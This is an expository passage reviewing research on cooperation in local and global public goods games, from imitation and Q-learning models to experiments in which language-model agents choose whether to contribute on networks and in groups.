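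*Naïve Imitation and Partial Cooperation in a Local Public Goods Model* (Herings, Peeters and colleagues, 2019) adds an option between full contribution and full defection, called partial cooperation, in which a player cooperates with only one of their two neighbours. Partial cooperation limits the spread of full contribution, and it never coexists with full contribution or full defection once copying no longer changes anyone's behaviour. Clusters of contributors usually help contribution survive, but in this model fairly large initial clusters let partial cooperation spread. Players in the local contribution game cannot choose partial cooperation.

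### Learning from rewards

A reinforcement learner is a program that adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, the program keeps an estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. After every round it revises the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + δ × best estimate in the next situation).

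The learning rate α sets how much the latest round counts. Unlike a player who copies, a Q-learner can come to value later rounds, because the formula includes δ. If its neighbours' last actions are part of the situation, it can also learn that defecting leads to a situation with low rewards.

In principle, such learners can reach many of the outcomes in the folk theorem, but they may not do so in practice. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) analyses what is possible for Q-learning and related methods, using equilibria in which players remember a limited number of rounds. *Algorithmic Learning in Local and Global Public Goods Games* (Herings, Michaelides and Seel, 2026) reports simulations of Q-learners in a repeated game with no last round. Each learner benefited only from its neighbours' contributions in the local version, and from everyone's in the global version.

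Almost no simulation ended in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A moderate share reached a Nash equilibrium in the global game, but many in the local game failed even the weakest test, which requires that no learner could gain by a single deviation from its strategy. The learners typically contributed conditionally and punished defection moderately. This behavior roughly resembles the theory but is not an exact best reply.

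Q-learners also cooperated more in the global game, whereas players who copy others cooperate more in the local one. In the global game everyone receives the same benefit, so a defector always earns more than a contributor, and copying spreads defection. Q-learners do not compare their earnings with others', and they coordinated more easily on conditional strategies in the global game.

### An all-or-nothing game

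Meylahn (2025), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in the All-or-Nothing Public Goods game on Networks*, studied learners who form beliefs about others but consider only the current round. In each round, a random player and all her neighbours form a group of k players. A defector gets 1, while a contributor gets λ if everyone in the group contributes and 0 otherwise. Each player's λ is random, and she sees it before choosing.

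Every player keeps an estimate x of the chance that another player will contribute. After a round in which she takes part, she revises it:

new x = (1 − α)x + α × (share of the others who contributed).

The player contributes if x^(k−1) × λ is at least 1, since all k − 1 others have to contribute too. At x = 0.8, she needs a λ of at least about 2 with three others in the group, and at least about 4.8 with seven.

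Meylahn proves that on any connected network the players eventually either all contribute forever or all defect forever. A chance run of identical choices can always bring everyone's estimate close to 0 or close to 1. Each further round of the same choice then strengthens that belief, and with some probability the players never switch again. Given unlimited time, one of these runs is certain to become permanent.

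"Eventually" can be a very long time. Meylahn simulated 50 players at random points in a square with sides of length 1 and linked those within a given distance of each other. The table shows how 500 runs at each distance ended, with α = 0.3.

| Linking distance | All contribute | All defect | Still mixed after 10 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 48% | 0% | 52% |
| 0.20 | 0% | 37% | 63% |
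| 0.25 | 0% | 95% | 5% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 99% | 1% |

In the mixed states, trust was high in sparse parts of the network and low in dense parts. On circles where everyone had the same number of neighbours, mixed states did not last. With two neighbours each, all runs ended in full contribution. With four, about half did, and with six or eight, none did. The turning point at four depends on the distribution of λ that Meylahn chose, but larger groups make contributing riskier under any distribution.

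This result is compatible with the forward-looking models in which links help. In Meylahn's simulations λ is always at least 1, so full contribution is already an equilibrium of a single round, and players need to trust one another but do not need the threat of punishment. Density hurts because one defector ruins the good for the whole group, whereas in the local contribution game a defector withholds only her own contribution.

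### Language models on networks

A large language model is a program trained on text that generates text in reply to a prompt. In these experiments, the prompt gives the rules and some of the history, and the reply contains the model's choice. A model that contributes in every round may be responding to how its choice could affect later rounds, or it may be repeating a cooperative pattern from its training. The level of contributions is consistent with both explanations. A better test would be whether contributions change when the future consequences change, for example when the last round is announced or when partners do not react to defection.

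In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025) put eight agents on a network for 16 rounds. Each started with $1 and could pay $0.05 per neighbour to give each neighbour $0.10. After every round, agents could drop or add some links. The agents used small, free models from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the share of choices that were contributions when all eight agents used the same model.

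| Model | Small-world network | Network with hubs | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma3 | 19% | 47% | 76% |
| Phi3 | 32% | 40% | 43% |

Fardnia and colleagues credit the random structure with raising cooperation. But in their mixed-model runs, the random network also started with the fewest links, an average of 2.5 neighbours per agent against 6.25 on the small-world network. Agents had to defect when they could not afford to contribute. If all its neighbours defected, a contributor with six neighbours would run short of money after three rounds, while with two its dollar would last ten. Some of the difference in cooperation between networks could therefore come from agents with more neighbours running out of money sooner.

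Mistral seems to contribute out of habit. In groups that mixed all four models, it still contributed at least 94% of the time, even though the Phi3 agents did so only 28% to 37% of the time. Contributions also depended heavily on the prompt. They averaged 65% with a neutral prompt, 93% when the prompt asked agents to maximise society's wealth, and 89% when it asked them to maximise their own. The 89% could reflect foresight, since agents could drop a neighbour who defected. The experiment can't settle this, because the agents never knew how many rounds there would be and the experiment did not vary this. The prompt also called the game a public goods game, which a model could recognise from its training.

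*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) tries to limit such recall. It uses the fixed networks and payoffs of the experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, but labels the two actions green and brown. Each agent sees only what its neighbours did and earned in the previous round, so it cannot respond to their older defections. As the title indicates, a group of models can cooperate like a human group without its members deciding as people do. A matching cooperation rate is therefore weak evidence that either group uses trigger strategies.

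In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), the network determines what agents see, while the good benefits the whole group, as in Wolitzky's model of global goods. Each token in the pool becomes five, which ten agents share equally. If every agent saw everything, grim trigger would sustain full contribution at any δ of at least 1/9. But agents read in the prompt that everyone is better off when contributions are high and that they should consider how their choice affects later rounds, so those that contribute may only be following this advice.

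### Does a known end matter?

The other experiments with language models use groups or pairs without a network. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of ten played for ten rounds, using GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, all now older models. The experimenters tripled the contributions and divided them equally. Half of the groups knew the game would last ten rounds, and the other half read that it would continue indefinitely.

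Without help, contributions typically started at about 55% of an agent's wealth and then declined. Adding one program that always contributed everything stopped most of the decline, and adding two reversed it. Hu and colleagues do not separately estimate the effect of the game's known end, although their design could have allowed it.

The agents' behaviour in a final round, played once with nine strangers and no history, is more telling. GPT-4.1 had started the repeated game with the highest contributions but invested very little in this round. DeepSeek-V3 invested about four of its ten tokens, and Gemini remained generous. The theory predicts a drop like GPT-4.1's for a player who contributes only because there are future rounds. Gemini's behaviour looks more like a general tendency to give. However, the final round removed both the agents' former partners and the prospect of future rounds,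 so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

Earlier language models behaved much like people in games with a known end. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, all from 2024, played in groups of three for ten announced rounds. Contribution rates started at roughly 40% to 60% and fell, faster when the prompt was in Vietnamese than when it was in English. Translating the prompt does not change the payoffs or the number of rounds, so planning ahead cannot fully explain how the models played.

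A drop in the last round is not always strategic either. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five production models in groups of six. Each player had 40 units and could pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, everyone lost their savings with probability p. Alongside five programs that always paid 2, Qwen3-235B paid 2 for nine rounds and then usually nothing, which left the group 2 units short. At p = 0.9, skipping the last payment lets the model keep 2 more units but lowers its expected savings from 20 to 2.2. The model skipped that payment about as often when the group needed it to reach the target as when it did not.

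### Habit, prompts and reasoning

The same experiment included a case with p = 0, where there was no disaster to prevent and any money put in the pool was lost. The table shows how much of its 40 units the average player paid over the whole game when all six players used the same model. In the last three columns, the prompt had neutral wording and an instruction that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

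| Model | No risk, standard prompt | No risk, own payoff only | 10% risk, own payoff only | 90% risk, own payoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Four of the five models contributed even when there was nothing to protect. Neutral wording without the stated goal barely changed this, so loaded words such as "disaster" do not explain it. The standard prompt also included a hint about an equal split, which comes to 2 units per round. When the experimenters removed the hint, the first three models in the table still contributed 20 to 22 units on average at low and high risk, but Qwen3-235B's average rose from 18.4 to 34.7 and Grok 4.20's from 35.1 to 40. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved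 from low contributions at low risk to the full share at high risk, and only when the prompt stated the goal. Three models mostly answered correctly when asked in separate calls which plan would earn more, yet they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. Huynh and colleagues call this a default, meaning behaviour that hardly depends on the incentives.

The models reacted to their partners. Most contributed less when Grok 4.20, which usually contributed too much, filled more of the other seats. But none consistently chose the best reply to fixed partners, and two kept contributing heavily after the group was certain to succeed or fail. The models are recent, but they are the kind that companies might deploy in large numbers rather than the companies' strongest, and at least two ran without extended reasoning.

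Reasoning may not make models better at repeated games. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step, with conventional ones in a public-goods game where agents could punish one another. The reasoning models tended to free-ride. Free-riding is the best strategy in a single round without punishment, and the models may have applied it to a game where it isn't. The models tested are more than a year old.

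Some models do punish defection. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had pairs of Gemma-3-12B agents play the prisoner's dilemma for 30 rounds without telling them the length. One action in ten went wrong at random. Agents that could not exchange messages played much like an unforgiving form of tit-for-tat, the strategy of repeating the partner's last action. After mutual defection, they returned to cooperation only 9% of the time, compared with 22% for agents that could send messages. The theory requires this kind of conditional behaviour, but an agent could just as easily retaliate out of habit, without planning ahead.

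### When users copy successful agents

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, combined strategies written by language models with imitation. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies for a 20-round public-goods game and translated them into code. Some prompts asked for a selfish strategy and others for one that served the group. In a population of 512 simulated users, those with low payoffs then tended to switch to the model and prompt type used by someone who had earned more.

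Gemini's selfish strategies contributed far more than those of the other two models in every round except the last, when Gemini's were slightly more likely to defect. A self-interested player would behave this way if she expected others to reward her contributions until the end.

With copying, users in groups of four reached 65% of the way from the lowest possible total payoff to the highest. In groups of 64, they reached only 4%, and selfish prompts took over. Small groups sometimes consist entirely of contributors, who then do well enough for others to copy them, as blocks of contributors do on a ring. Contributors also get more back in small groups. The experimenters doubled each contribution before dividing it, so a contributor got back half of it in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. Strategies could depend only on how many players had contributed in the previous round,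 not on which ones, so none could single out a free rider.
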